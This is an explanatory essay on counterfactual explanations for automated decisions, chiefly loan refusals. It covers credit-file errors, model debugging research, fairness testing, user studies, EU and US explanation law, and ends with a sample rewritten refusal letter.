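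Complaints are a poor substitute for such studies, because some are mistaken and many people with errors never complain. According to the National Consumer Law Center, 5 million people complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, about the three big agencies in 2025. That shows widespread frustration, but it doesn't show how common errors are. The share of complaints that succeed is no better a measure, because it also depends on how the agencies choose to respond. ProPublica, a news organisation that analysed the federal complaint data, found that TransUnion granted relief at a fairly steady rate for years, but that the rate began to fall sharply in the summer of 2025 and had roughly halved by October.

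The FTC's number also depends on how willing agencies are to accept disputes, because the study counted a correction only when an agency changed a report. If agencies became equally reluctant to accept ordinary disputes, a repeat of the study would find fewer errors in files that were just as inaccurate.

None of these sources measured how many refusals an accurate record would have reversed. Consequential errors are probably more common among people whom a lender has refused than among consumers in general, because harmful errors help to cause refusals. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 applicants should have got a loan but are refused because of an error, and that the lender refuses 20% of the other 950. It then refuses 240 people, 21% of them because of an error. The 50 is an assumption based on the FTC's 5%, which concerned risk and interest rates, not refusals. The FTC's figure is also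 a poor guide to errors in tax, benefit or medical records, which other organisations collect differently.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

An applicant whose record is accurate may still suspect that the lender misjudged her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation cannot establish that the lender did so, even when combined with sound common sense. They reach similar conclusions about the surrogate tool LIME and about Anchors, which looks for facts that nearly guarantee the same output for similar inputs.

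They distinguish two ways for a refusal to be wrong. It is "normatively" incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is "epistemically" incorrect if her probability of repaying, given her true features, was above the threshold the lender chose. The lender never sees this probability, only a model's estimate of it based on recorded features.

People who hope to contest decisions with counterfactuals often rely on the rule of thumb that very similar people should get the same decision. The rule has exceptions, such as when one applicant is 17 and the other, at 18, is old enough to sign a contract. But if the rule holds for a refused applicant and a counterfactual input very close to hers, the system must be wrong about at least one of them, because it treats them differently. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that there is then an incorrect decision somewhere in the applicant's neighbourhood,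 though their proof doesn't show where.

They give a striking example from the German credit data. A model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344, and would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help. Yet the refusal may have been right, and the approval of the larger loan the mistake. (The model was a decision tree that was right 68% of the time. Since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everyone would have done better, so the example doesn't show how often a competent lender's model behaves like this.)

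The error can lie entirely in the model's decision about the counterfactual, as a simple example shows. Suppose each applicant has one feature, *x*, between 0 and 1, which is also her true probability of repaying, and the threshold for approval is 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2*x* when *x* is below 0.5, so it gives an applicant at 0.2 an estimate of 0.4 and correctly refuses her. Just above *x* = 0.25, its estimate passes 0.5, and it approves people who have only about a 25% chance of repaying. A counterfactual there is close to the applicant and should also be refused, so the model is wrong to approve it. If she used it to demand an approval, she would be asking the lender to make the same error about her.

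LIME supports only the even weaker conclusion that the model's estimated probability is wrong somewhere near the person's data, and that error may not affect any decision. Since most models are wrong somewhere, Freiesleben and colleagues regard all these findings as a starting point for a challenge, not as grounds for reversing a decision.

Their negative result covers only what follows from an explanation and a rule of thumb. Aisha, the mortgage applicant, also knows her true debt-to-income ratio, so she can still infer that her bank's record was wrong.

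Freiesleben and colleagues count incorrect data among three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. They prove that if a person can show what her true values are, and the model gives the other decision for those values, the original decision was epistemically incorrect. The proof assumes that the model is right, which they defend by pointing out that a lender who denied this would have to doubt the model it relies on. So in the case of the mixed file, documents showing the applicant's true income and debt, together with the approval on the second run, are enough to challenge the refusal. This evidence shows that she met the lender's own standard, but not that she would have repaid.

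Other models that the lender could equally well have trained also provide evidence. If six of ten such models refuse an applicant and four approve her, at least four are wrong about her, whichever decision is correct. The smaller share, here 40%, is an estimate of the minimum probability that a model picked at random from this group is wrong about her. This assumes that her recorded values are accurate, so the lender should finish checking the data before comparing models.

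The remaining kind is evidence that the model did not use, such as the early drafts of a student accused of cheating. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, if predictions make the best possible use of the data, adding evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. In practice, a lender rarely has a model that can use a new kind of fact, so the applicant has to persuade a person that the fact matters.

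## Finding faults in a model

Correcting an applicant's file doesn't help if the lender's model or rules are at fault. Finding such faults is a job for the lender's engineers or an outside auditor, who, unlike applicants, can search for counterfactuals to hundreds of decisions and see what those counterfactuals have in common.

### From suspect decisions to a repair

The work has six steps:

1. Collect decisions that look wrong, and a comparison group of decisions that look right.
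2. For each one, search for changes that would have flipped it, and confirm them on the whole decision system.
3. Look for features that recur more often in the suspect group than in the comparison group.
4. Form a hypothesis about the fault.
5. Test the hypothesis on fresh cases that played no part in suggesting it.
6. Repair the system and run the fresh cases again, along with any that the repair might harm.

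Suppose the invented lender's staff review 200 refusals and consider 40 of them mistaken. In 35 of the 40, either lowering the applicant's income to £60,000 or giving them two years in the job would have led to approval. The same is true of only three of the other 160. The engineers suspect that the rule about high incomes in new jobs is refusing people whose salaries are genuine. They test this on the next month's applications, after staff have verified the payslips, and find that it is. They then change the rule so that it triggers a request for payslips instead of a refusal. Because the lender introduced the rule to stop fabrication, they then have to count both the fabricated salaries that get through and the genuine earners who now get loans.

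The comparison group matters because the search favours some features whether or not the model misuses them. With the distance function used so far, the closest counterfactual for most refused applicants is a higher income. Income would therefore top any list of recurring features even if the lender used it properly.

Engineers can also write new cases. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, including ones that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In its data, 83% of the sentence pairs with clashing extreme words, such as "always" in one sentence and "never" in the other, were contradictions. A classifier could score well by spotting these words without comparing what the sentences mean. The program rewrites a pair so that the clashing words disappear but the contradiction remains. A classifier that no longer answers "contradiction" for the new pair was probably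 relying on the words.

### The blond man

Image classifiers often learn a coincidence in the training data instead of the thing they are supposed to detect. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes a model that seemed to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays but relied on markers that differed between hospitals. Ordinary testing tends to miss such faults because the test images often contain the same coincidence.

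*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses counterfactuals both to find these faults and to repair them. In one test, a classifier labels people in photographs as blond or not blond. The training photographs include few blond men, so the classifier can do well by relying partly on whether the person is a woman. When a program altered pictures of blond women until the classifier no longer labelled them blond, the result was sometimes a blond man. Anyone comparing the two pictures can see that the hair hasn't changed, so the classifier must have responded to something else.

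Bender and colleagues call an altered picture a "false counterfactual" if it changes the classifier's answer without changing the feature that the answer should depend on. The name can mislead, because it is true that the classifier would have given a different answer for the altered picture, and this is why the picture exposes the fault.

The developers repair the classifier in repeated rounds. A program generates counterfactuals for the training images, and a "teacher" marks each as true or false. The developers add the false ones to the training data with their correct labels, so the blond man is labelled blond, and retrain the classifier. This adds examples of the group that the data lacked, and nobody has to suspect in advance that sex is the problem. To decide which version to keep, the developers generate counterfactuals for separate validation images and measure the share that the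 teacher accepts. Ordinary accuracy on those images could mislead them, because the images may also include too few blond men.

The other four tests involved synthetic squares, smiling faces with a copyright tag in the corner, tissue slides from different hospitals, and a count of rat egg follicles, which the chemical company BASF uses to test for toxicity. Bender and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing repairs on all five datasets, with especially large gains where data were scarce and the coincidence was strong. Delzer and Bender later compared several repairs under such conditions and found this one the most consistently effective. Both had worked on the method, so this isn't independent confirmation. The teacher can be a person, but for thousands of images the researchers suggest using a model trained on data without the coincidence. A developer with a real fault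 to find may not have such data.

Developers need to measure a repair's effect on the group that the fault harmed. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) shows why, using a different technique in which people delete unwanted concepts from a model. On a set of bird photographs, deletion alone improved accuracy for the worst-served group by only 2.5% in one type of model and made it substantially worse in another. Retraining on the same biased data could also bring the deleted association back. A more targeted retraining improved accuracy for the worst-served group by 7.5% in the first type of model and 26.1% in the second.

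### Testing for race, sex or age

If a counterfactual includes a change of race, and the decision would stay the same without that change, the decision depended on race. But Wachter and colleagues cautioned after their law-school experiment that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depends on.

Even changing only the attribute in one person's file can miss the problem. Suppose another lender uses the invented formula but subtracts 0.3 from women's scores. A woman with the same data as the first applicant scores −0.3. The closest counterfactual gives her an income of £57,500 and leaves her sex unchanged. Recording her as a man raises her score only to 0.0, so the lender still refuses. Neither result shows her sex affecting the decision. But if she earned £50,000, she would score 0.5 and the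 lender would refuse her, while a man with the same record would score 0.8 and get the loan.

To show that sex is irrelevant to the decision system, the auditor has to show that

*D*(*x*, woman) = *D*(*x*, man) for every *x*

where *D* is the decision system and *x* stands for all the other inputs together. In practice, the auditor runs many applications twice, changing only the recorded sex. As with a range of incomes, a clean sample shows only that exceptions are rare, and ruling them out takes a proof. Comparing scores as well as decisions makes the test more sensitive, and here it would reveal the 0.3 on the first pair.

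Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, ran a test of this kind on a network that distinguishes two invented animals by the position of their legs. They had also built weaker links between the kind of animal and its colour and shape, but none with the background. Changing one attribute at a time flipped the following shares of predictions:

| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Share of the change in score that the attribute explains |
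|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93.3% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75.1% |
| Shape | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Changing the background flipped nearly as many predictions as changing the shape did, but in no consistent direction. An auditor who counted only flips could mistake this instability for bias. The instability is still a fault, because it could cause someone to be refused a loan for no reason.

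Passing the paired test doesn't make a system fair. If women in a lender's area have spent less time in their jobs because of career breaks, the formula will put them at a disadvantage without using their sex. Matt Kusner and colleagues' fairness test checks whether the decision would stay the same if the person's race or sex were different, including the effects of that change on other features, but it requires a causal model. Wachter and colleagues think that large-scale statistics are probably better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias. They also note that a protected attribute's influence on a decision doesn't prove illegal discrimination, since there may be a legal justification.

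### Unrealistic inputs and real faults

People who attack image classifiers solve nearly the same problem as people who explain them. DeepFool, a well-known attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier give it another label. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name". Attacks and explanations differ mainly in their distance functions. Attacks usually make tiny changes to many pixels, while explanations make larger changes to a few features.

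Researchers disagree about which counterfactuals are adversarial. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites Timo Freiesleben's proposal that a counterfactual is adversarial if the model misclassifies it, but the paper itself counts one as adversarial if the change to every feature is small. The blond man is adversarial by the first definition but not by the second.

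An unrealistic input can expose a fault that no realistic one would. If the invented lender's software accepts negative numbers, an application like the first applicant's but with a debt of −£6,000 scores 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.8, and the lender approves it. This result is useless to the applicant, because nobody owes minus £6,000, but a clerk could type a minus sign by mistake or a fraudster could do it on purpose. A search restricted to realistic applications would have missed this fault, which the engineers should fix by making the software reject negative debts.

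In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023), Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues show the same conflict with a picture of a handwritten 9. They used three methods to find a version that a simple network would label 7. The 2017 method returned a picture almost indistinguishable from the original. A second method returned a picture that looked like an attack. REVISE, which uses another model trained on real images to keep its results realistic, returned a much more convincing 7. The network labelled all three 7 with high confidence. Someone who saw only the REVISE picture might conclude that the network recognises sevens much as people do, although it also gives that label to a picture that still looks like a 9.

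Realistic counterfactuals help when a person has to judge the results. Bender and colleagues use a search that avoids adversarial noise, because a person can recognise a blond man but can't learn much from scattered pixel changes. Developers therefore need a realistic search to find features that the model shouldn't use, and an unrestricted one to find inputs that it handles absurdly.

### Counterfactuals faithful to the model

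Altmeyer and his co-authors want a counterfactual to show what the model has learned, whether or not that resembles the world. They distinguish two properties. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it could have come from the real cases with the desired outcome, and *faithful* if it could have come from the cases that the model associates with that outcome. In symbols, with *x*′ for the counterfactual input, *y*⁺ for the desired outcome and θ for the model's parameters:

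- Plausible: *x*′ ~ *p*(*x* | *y*⁺)
- Faithful: *x*′ ~ *p*_θ(*x* | *y*⁺)

To measure faithfulness, they first generate inputs that the model treats as typical of the outcome. They start from random values and repeatedly nudge them in the direction that raises the model's score for that outcome, adding some noise each time. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual is its average distance from these generated inputs:

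unfaithfulness(*x*′) = (1/*n*) Σ distance(*x*′, *x̂*ᵢ)

Here *x̂*₁ to *x̂*ₙ are the generated inputs. Replacing them with real cases that have the desired outcome gives the measure of implausibility.

Their search method, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual ones for missing the target and for distance. One discourages inputs that are atypical of the outcome according to the model, and the other discourages inputs for which the model's prediction is uncertain. The table gives results for Californian house price data, and lower numbers are better. The first model is a group of ordinary neural networks, and the second is a group that also learned to generate realistic examples.

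| Model and search method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks, ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks, REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks, 2017 method | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Generative networks, ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Generative networks, REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Generative networks, 2017 method | 1.71 | 0.99 |

REVISE gives equally realistic counterfactuals for ordinary and generative networks, so its results don't reveal the fault in the ordinary ones. ECCCo's counterfactuals are far less realistic for the ordinary networks than for the generative ones, which suggests that the ordinary networks represent the data poorly. The pattern was the same for ordinary networks on credit data, where ECCCo scored 3.84 for unfaithfulness and 2.13 for implausibility, compared with 4.09 and 0.63 for REVISE.

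ECCCo's gains in faithfulness are modest, about 9% over the 2017 method for the ordinary networks in the table. ECCCo also has an advantage on this measure, because its search and the procedure that generates the comparison inputs both favour inputs that score highly for the desired outcome. The measure works only for models with gradients, which excludes decision trees.

Faithfulness in this sense is not the same as truth. Every counterfactual in the table is valid, including the unfaithful ones. A developer needs to know that the network labels the barely altered 9 as a 7, even though the image may be far from anything the network treats as a typical 7. Developers can use ECCCo to see what a model has learned in general and attacks to find its isolated mistakes.

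A counterfactual used for troubleshooting has to be true of the system being repaired, including its errors, and not just of a surrogate model, but it can describe a person who couldn't exist.

### Training a model to rely less on age

*Counterfactual Training* uses faithful counterfactuals to repair the model. Throughout training, a program generates counterfactuals for the network and penalises it when they differ from real cases with the same outcome. If the developer wants to protect a feature, such as age, the program holds its value fixed and leaves it out of the penalty. This should push the network to rely on other features instead. Altmeyer and colleagues prove that it does for a simple linear classifier under certain assumptions about the data.

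They then tested the method on neural networks, protecting age in three datasets about people. The table shows how sensitive the networks were to age after ordinary and after counterfactual training. The last column shows the change in how far the other features had to move to reach a valid counterfactual when age stayed fixed.

| Data | Sensitivity, ordinary training | Sensitivity, counterfactual training | Change in distance |
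|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes (Adult) | 0.74 | 0.48 | −4% (not significant) |
| Credit-card defaults | 0.20 | 0.00 | +18% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.16 | 0.71 | −66% |

On the credit-card data, the method removed nearly all measured sensitivity to age, though applicants would have had to change more to be accepted. On Give Me Some Credit, another lending dataset, this distance fell by two thirds, but sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. A developer who measured only the distance would have thought the model was repaired when the original fault had become worse.

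The experiments also offer some evidence that faithful counterfactuals are more useful for repairing models than merely realistic ones. Training generally worked better with counterfactuals from ECCCo than with those from REVISE or the 2017 method. With ECCCo, the trained networks' counterfactuals became about 10% more plausible on both lending datasets, but did not improve significantly on the census data by the same measure.

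### Whether people find more faults

In all these repairs, a program did the searching. Showing people counterfactuals and relying on them to notice a fault has produced weaker results.

Sixt and colleagues tested this with their invented animals and 240 lay participants. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's score, with no explanation. Another saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the network's output changed. A third saw groups of image regions that a program had identified as concepts. Participants then judged which attributes affected the network's output. Those who saw the sorted pictures did better than those who saw the concepts, and about as well as those who saw the counterfactuals, though counterfactuals helped people identify some attributes more accurately.

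In an earlier study with 50 people, participants struggled to find both biases from the sorted pictures, so a better method had plenty of room to improve on them. But the participants were not engineers, and they could only look at pictures that others had chosen. An engineer who can form a hypothesis and run new cases has a much stronger tool. The study is a good reason to start by sorting cases by score and looking at them, which takes little work, before building a counterfactual generator.

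Experiments on related tasks have also had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes an experiment in which counterfactuals helped people predict an app's decisions better than causal explanations or no explanation did. In another, counterfactuals did not improve people's knowledge of the subject compared with no explanation, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong, which is worrying for anyone who relies on staff to spot mistaken decisions.

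People may also understand a fault and do nothing about it. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) tested non-counterfactual explanations that linked large forecasting errors to unusual input values. The explanations helped users understand the errors but had no effect on their trust in the model or their support for deploying it. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues similarly found that participants judged a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. A lender would therefore be wise to decide before an audit which findings will stop it from using a model.

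## Giving the explanation to the person affected

An engineer who doubts a counterfactual can run the system again to check it, but an applicant usually has only the lender's letter. How much the letter helps her depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her and on how she interprets it.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Article 22 permits them only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and, at least for decisions of this kind, to "meaningful information about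 the logic involved".

Lawyers disputed what that phrase required until 27 February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company later sent her a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, this information showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had classed her as not creditworthy. The Vienna court worried that companies would be free to supply false information if people could not check it.

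The Court held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of the explanation is to let her contest the decision, so the company must make it concise and intelligible. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because most people could not use either to understand what had happened to them.

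The Court also mentioned something close to a counterfactual explanation. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release summarising the judgment, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This wording allows other methods, and it doesn't make every counterfactual sufficient, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

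If the invented lender were subject to the GDPR, its letter about an income of £50,000 would probably not comply, because the applicant could not tell from it that the lender had used her missed payment. A letter that listed all four inputs and several counterfactuals would be much more likely to comply, but it would also have to be accurate. A lender that took the figure of £40,000 from a faulty surrogate model would be describing a procedure that it never applied.

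The Vienna court's expert wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. Such a list can expose other people's data or a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union therefore requires a company that raises this objection to give the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria's general rule that trade secrets defeat the right of access is not compatible with the GDPR. The regulator or court can therefore check a counterfactual even if the applicant can't.

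### Consumer credit and high-risk AI

Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender might try to avoid it by having an official approve each refusal. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, is broader. It lets consumers ask for human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can then get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. They can also give their view and ask for a review.

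A counterfactual would show her one effect on the decision but not explain the logic or the risks. The directive requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances. It does not separately require the explanation to be accurate, but a false account of an assessment could hardly count as an explanation of it.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people affected by certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The right applies when an organisation uses the system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The letter about income would give her one element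 but would not explain the system's role. As with the directive, the duty to explain implies that the explanation must be accurate, but no separate rule requires it.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. Amendments in force since July 2026 have moved the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so an applicant may not be able to rely on it before the later date. It also applies only where other EU law does not already give her the same right.

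### Specific reasons in the United States

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles an applicant who is refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender may not simply write that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. It need not explain how a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying more.

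The commentary suggests several ways to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the minimum. Suppose people who only just qualified with the invented lender had, on average, an income of £35,000, a debt of £10,000, three years in their job and 0.5 missed payments.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average points of those who just qualified | Shortfall |
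|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Debt | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Years in current job | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The missed payment is the main reason, followed by income and time in the job. A letter that mentioned only the £50,000 would be true and would report the closest counterfactual, but it would omit the main reason. A lender can add counterfactuals to a notice under Regulation B, but it can't rely on the closest one to supply the reasons.

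The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to algorithms in guidance from 2022 and 2023. It told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving specific reasons, and that they could not pick the closest item on a standard checklist if it did not reflect the real reason. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025 and has since taken a narrower view of its role. Lenders should therefore look to the regulation itself, which has no exception for algorithms and is binding even if guidance is withdrawn.

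### A score that people can calculate

In 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, moved to a score that adds up points from twelve published criteria. A person can now work out for herself what would have changed her score.

The invented lender could do the same with its four inputs. This would have exposed the pair of errors from the mixed file, which the list of single changes missed. The applicant would have calculated a score of 0.8 from her own documents, seen that the lender had given her 0.0, and known that something in the record was wrong. (Two errors that cancelled out would leave the total unchanged, so she would still need the recorded values.)

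A short table of points is also far easier to understand than the complex formulas that the Court of Justice considered inadequate. But a published table explains only the score, and a bank that buys the score may add its own data and rules, as the invented lender does with high incomes in new jobs. A lender that uses a large neural network has no such table to publish, so it would have to adopt a simpler model first.

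### Judges who took the changes as real

Even an accurate counterfactual can mislead someone who does not realise it is hypothetical. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) interviewed eight sitting US state judges with an average of 16.4 years on the bench. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants awaiting trial on their risk of missing a hearing or being arrested again. A separate table turns those scores into a recommendation about release.

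The researchers gave the judges invented defendants based on real case records and asked them to think aloud while deciding on release. They then showed the judges single changes to each defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation, and asked whether they wanted to revise their decisions. The judges had about an hour each and completed 4.4 cases on average.

At first, all eight judges took the changes as new facts about the defendant. One saw a counterfactual with one failure to appear instead of two, and asked whether that was what he was now looking at. Several were confused when some changes led to a stricter recommendation and others to a more lenient one, since a defendant's record could not have changed in both ways. Once the researchers explained that the facts had not changed, the judges ignored the counterfactuals and kept their original decisions.

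More training did not help. The first four judges had a short tutorial and comprehension questions. The other four also had a live presentation on what a counterfactual was and how a judge might use it. Nearly all of these four could explain the idea correctly, but they behaved like the first four. Only one judge described a use for the information. If one small change moved the recommendation by several steps, this judge would begin to question the tool.

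Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is part of the reason. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently. The counterfactuals instead described how a tool would have treated a defendant with a different past. A judge who mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one might detain somebody because of it.

Eight interviews can't show how common the mistake is. The judges were also deciding about other people, whereas a loan applicant knows she does not earn £50,000. But she may not know what is in her credit file, so "if you had missed no payments" could leave her unsure whether the lender had recorded a missed payment or was just giving an example. Staff who review her complaint are in much the same position as the judges. A lender can reduce the risk for both by listing the recorded facts first and the hypothetical changes separately.

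### Advice that people follow too closely

A reader who understands a counterfactual may still use it badly. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 100, 100 and 102 participants. Each participant played a career counsellor helping students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had up to five stars in each of four skills, and a simple formula hidden from participants determined who was accepted. Participants could choose up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star.

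The participants aimed to get the student accepted, and to do so in as few semesters as possible because the student was struggling to pay rent. The formula did not include time. In half of the tasks in the first two experiments, the courses that best fitted the explanation took two semesters. In the other half they took three, although a different selection would have got the student accepted in two. The researchers compared several kinds of explanation with reason codes, a ranked list of the three most important skills, similar to the reasons American lenders give.

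The second figure in each cell of the table is for reason codes. The numbers of semesters are averages for successful applications, so they lie between 2 and 3.

| Explanation compared with reason codes | Accepted | Semesters when the timetable suited the explanation | Semesters when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.00 / 2.08 | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bars showing each skill's importance | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.09 / 2.06 | 2.62 / 2.52 |
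| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.95 / 2.36 |

Showing participants one counterfactual did not significantly raise the acceptance rate, and it led to slower plans when the timetable did not suit it. Most participants simply followed the counterfactual, while those who saw reason codes more often looked for another route when the most important course came too late. Showing two counterfactuals raised the acceptance rate by about 16 percentage points, but plans were again slower when neither suited the timetable. When one did, participants needed 2.13 semesters, compared with 2.34 for those who saw reason codes.

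Nevertheless, 74% of people in the first experiment preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, often because counterfactuals gave exact numbers. A lender that chose its format by asking customers which they preferred would not have noticed the slower plans.

The experiments show that a valid counterfactual can draw attention away from a better option, but they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers designed the timetables to produce the conflict. The formula was also simple enough for a ranking of skills to be a good guide. With the invented lender, a ranking would not reveal that an income of £65,000 leads to refusal. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend looking beyond counterfactuals and, where lenders do use them, giving several. The loan applicant's employer pays nobody in her post more than £35,000, so a second route that starts from that salary would help her more than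 a more precise version of the first.

### Points and ranges

People also have to judge applications that do not match the counterfactual exactly. VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared explanations that gave a single value for each input with explanations that gave a range. They trained a model on loan data and randomly assigned 252 people to one of six versions, which presented either single values or ranges as a table of numbers, as sentences or as a diagram. Any combination of values within the ranges guaranteed approval.

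Each participant saw twelve refusals and answered twelve questions of three kinds:

- Which of three changes was most likely to get the application approved?
- Would the model approve a particular new application?
- Which input of an approved application, if it changed slightly, was most likely to lead to a refusal?

People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for people who saw points. They also rated their own understanding higher, at 18.33 out of 25 against 13.49. The format of the explanation (table, sentences or diagram) had no significant effect on understanding, although people took about two minutes less with diagrams than with sentences.

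The comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 said they judged an application by how close it was to the point. This is unreliable because a nearby application may be refused and a distant one approved. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 said they checked whether the application's values fell inside them.

Part of this advantage arises because two of the three kinds of question were about new applications, and a range contains information about nearby applications that a point does not. But an applicant who reapplies faces the same problem, since her income will rarely match the figure in her letter. The result is good evidence for giving ranges to people who want advice, if the lender has established that each range is true throughout. It doesn't show that ranges help people contest a decision, which VanNostrand and colleagues did not test.

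Ranges didn't make everything clear. Across all versions, 69 people were puzzled about why the model favored particular values, such as a larger loan. A few suspected the lender was predatory. They understood what the model would do but wanted to know why anyone would design it that way.

### Dependence on whoever computes the explanation

Pamuk raises a similar objection in *Beyond Transparency*, writing about governments that use algorithms. She accepts that a correct counterfactual gives people more power to get what they want. But they have to take it on authority, because they can't examine the reasons behind it or see which alternatives the state left out. If the outcome matters enough to them, they have little choice but to comply, so the state gains power over how they live.

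Pamuk imagines that a child-protection agency, which already uses software to estimate the risk to children, gives parents counterfactual explanations. The agency might tell parents that they could keep their child if they gave up alcohol or moved house. They would probably try to comply, even if the advice made no sense to them. A human official can also make such demands, but parents can argue with an official. Pamuk adds that people who comply make the algorithm's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

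One possible reply is to give people independent access to the system. Freiesleben and colleagues propose allowing a limited number of "what-if" queries, so the loan applicant could enter an income of £35,000 with no debt and see the result. She would no longer have to trust the lender's choice of counterfactuals. Pamuk allows that counterfactuals need not be a problem if they could be complete, and this access brings an applicant closer to a complete set.

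But she would still have to trust that the form runs the system that refused her. Someone independent, such as a regulator, would need to compare the two. Pamuk makes the related point that ordinary people can't interpret published technical details, so they come to depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system. People depend on experts less when a form returns "approved" or "refused", because they can understand the answer themselves. But they would need expert help to find out whether the lender discriminates, since that takes thousands of paired queries and someone who knows how to design them.

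Access also gives the applicant no say in the rules. She could learn that each year in a job is worth 0.1 points and still have no way to ask why it should count. Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify publicly what a system is for, how its designers trained it, and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Her argument is weaker for a private lender, because a refused borrower can go elsewhere, though not if the other lenders rely on the same score. I think the reply answers her worry about dependence on selected facts, but not her worry about who sets the terms, which no refusal letter can settle, however accurate.

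### The refusal, rewritten

The original letter had one sentence: "If your income had been £50,000, we would have offered you the loan." The version below begins with the recorded data, so that the applicant can check it and won't mistake a hypothetical change for a fact. It then lists each change that would have been enough on its own, giving a range where every value in it would have been enough, and states what stays fixed. The advice is separate and offers two routes, which the lender promises to honour until a stated date. The dates and data sources are invented, and nobody has tested the wording on readers, which a real lender should do before using it.

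> On 5 October 2026, our software refused your loan application. It used these four facts from our records:
>
> - Income: £30,000 a year before tax (your payslips)
> - Debt: £10,000 (credit bureau)
> - Time in your current job: one year (your application form)
> - Missed payments: one (credit bureau)
>
> If any of these was wrong on that date, you can send us the correct figure and a document that shows it. We will correct the record and run the same system again.
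>
> Compared with people who only just qualified, your missed payment counted most against you. Your income and your time in the job came next, and counted equally.
>
> We would have approved this application if any one of these had been true and the other three facts had stayed the same:
>
> - Your income was between £50,000 and £60,000.
> - You had no missed payments.
> - You had been in your current job for nine years or more.
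>
> No other change to a single fact would have been enough. Having no debt would not have changed the decision. Nor would an income above £60,000, because at that level we require two years in the job.
>
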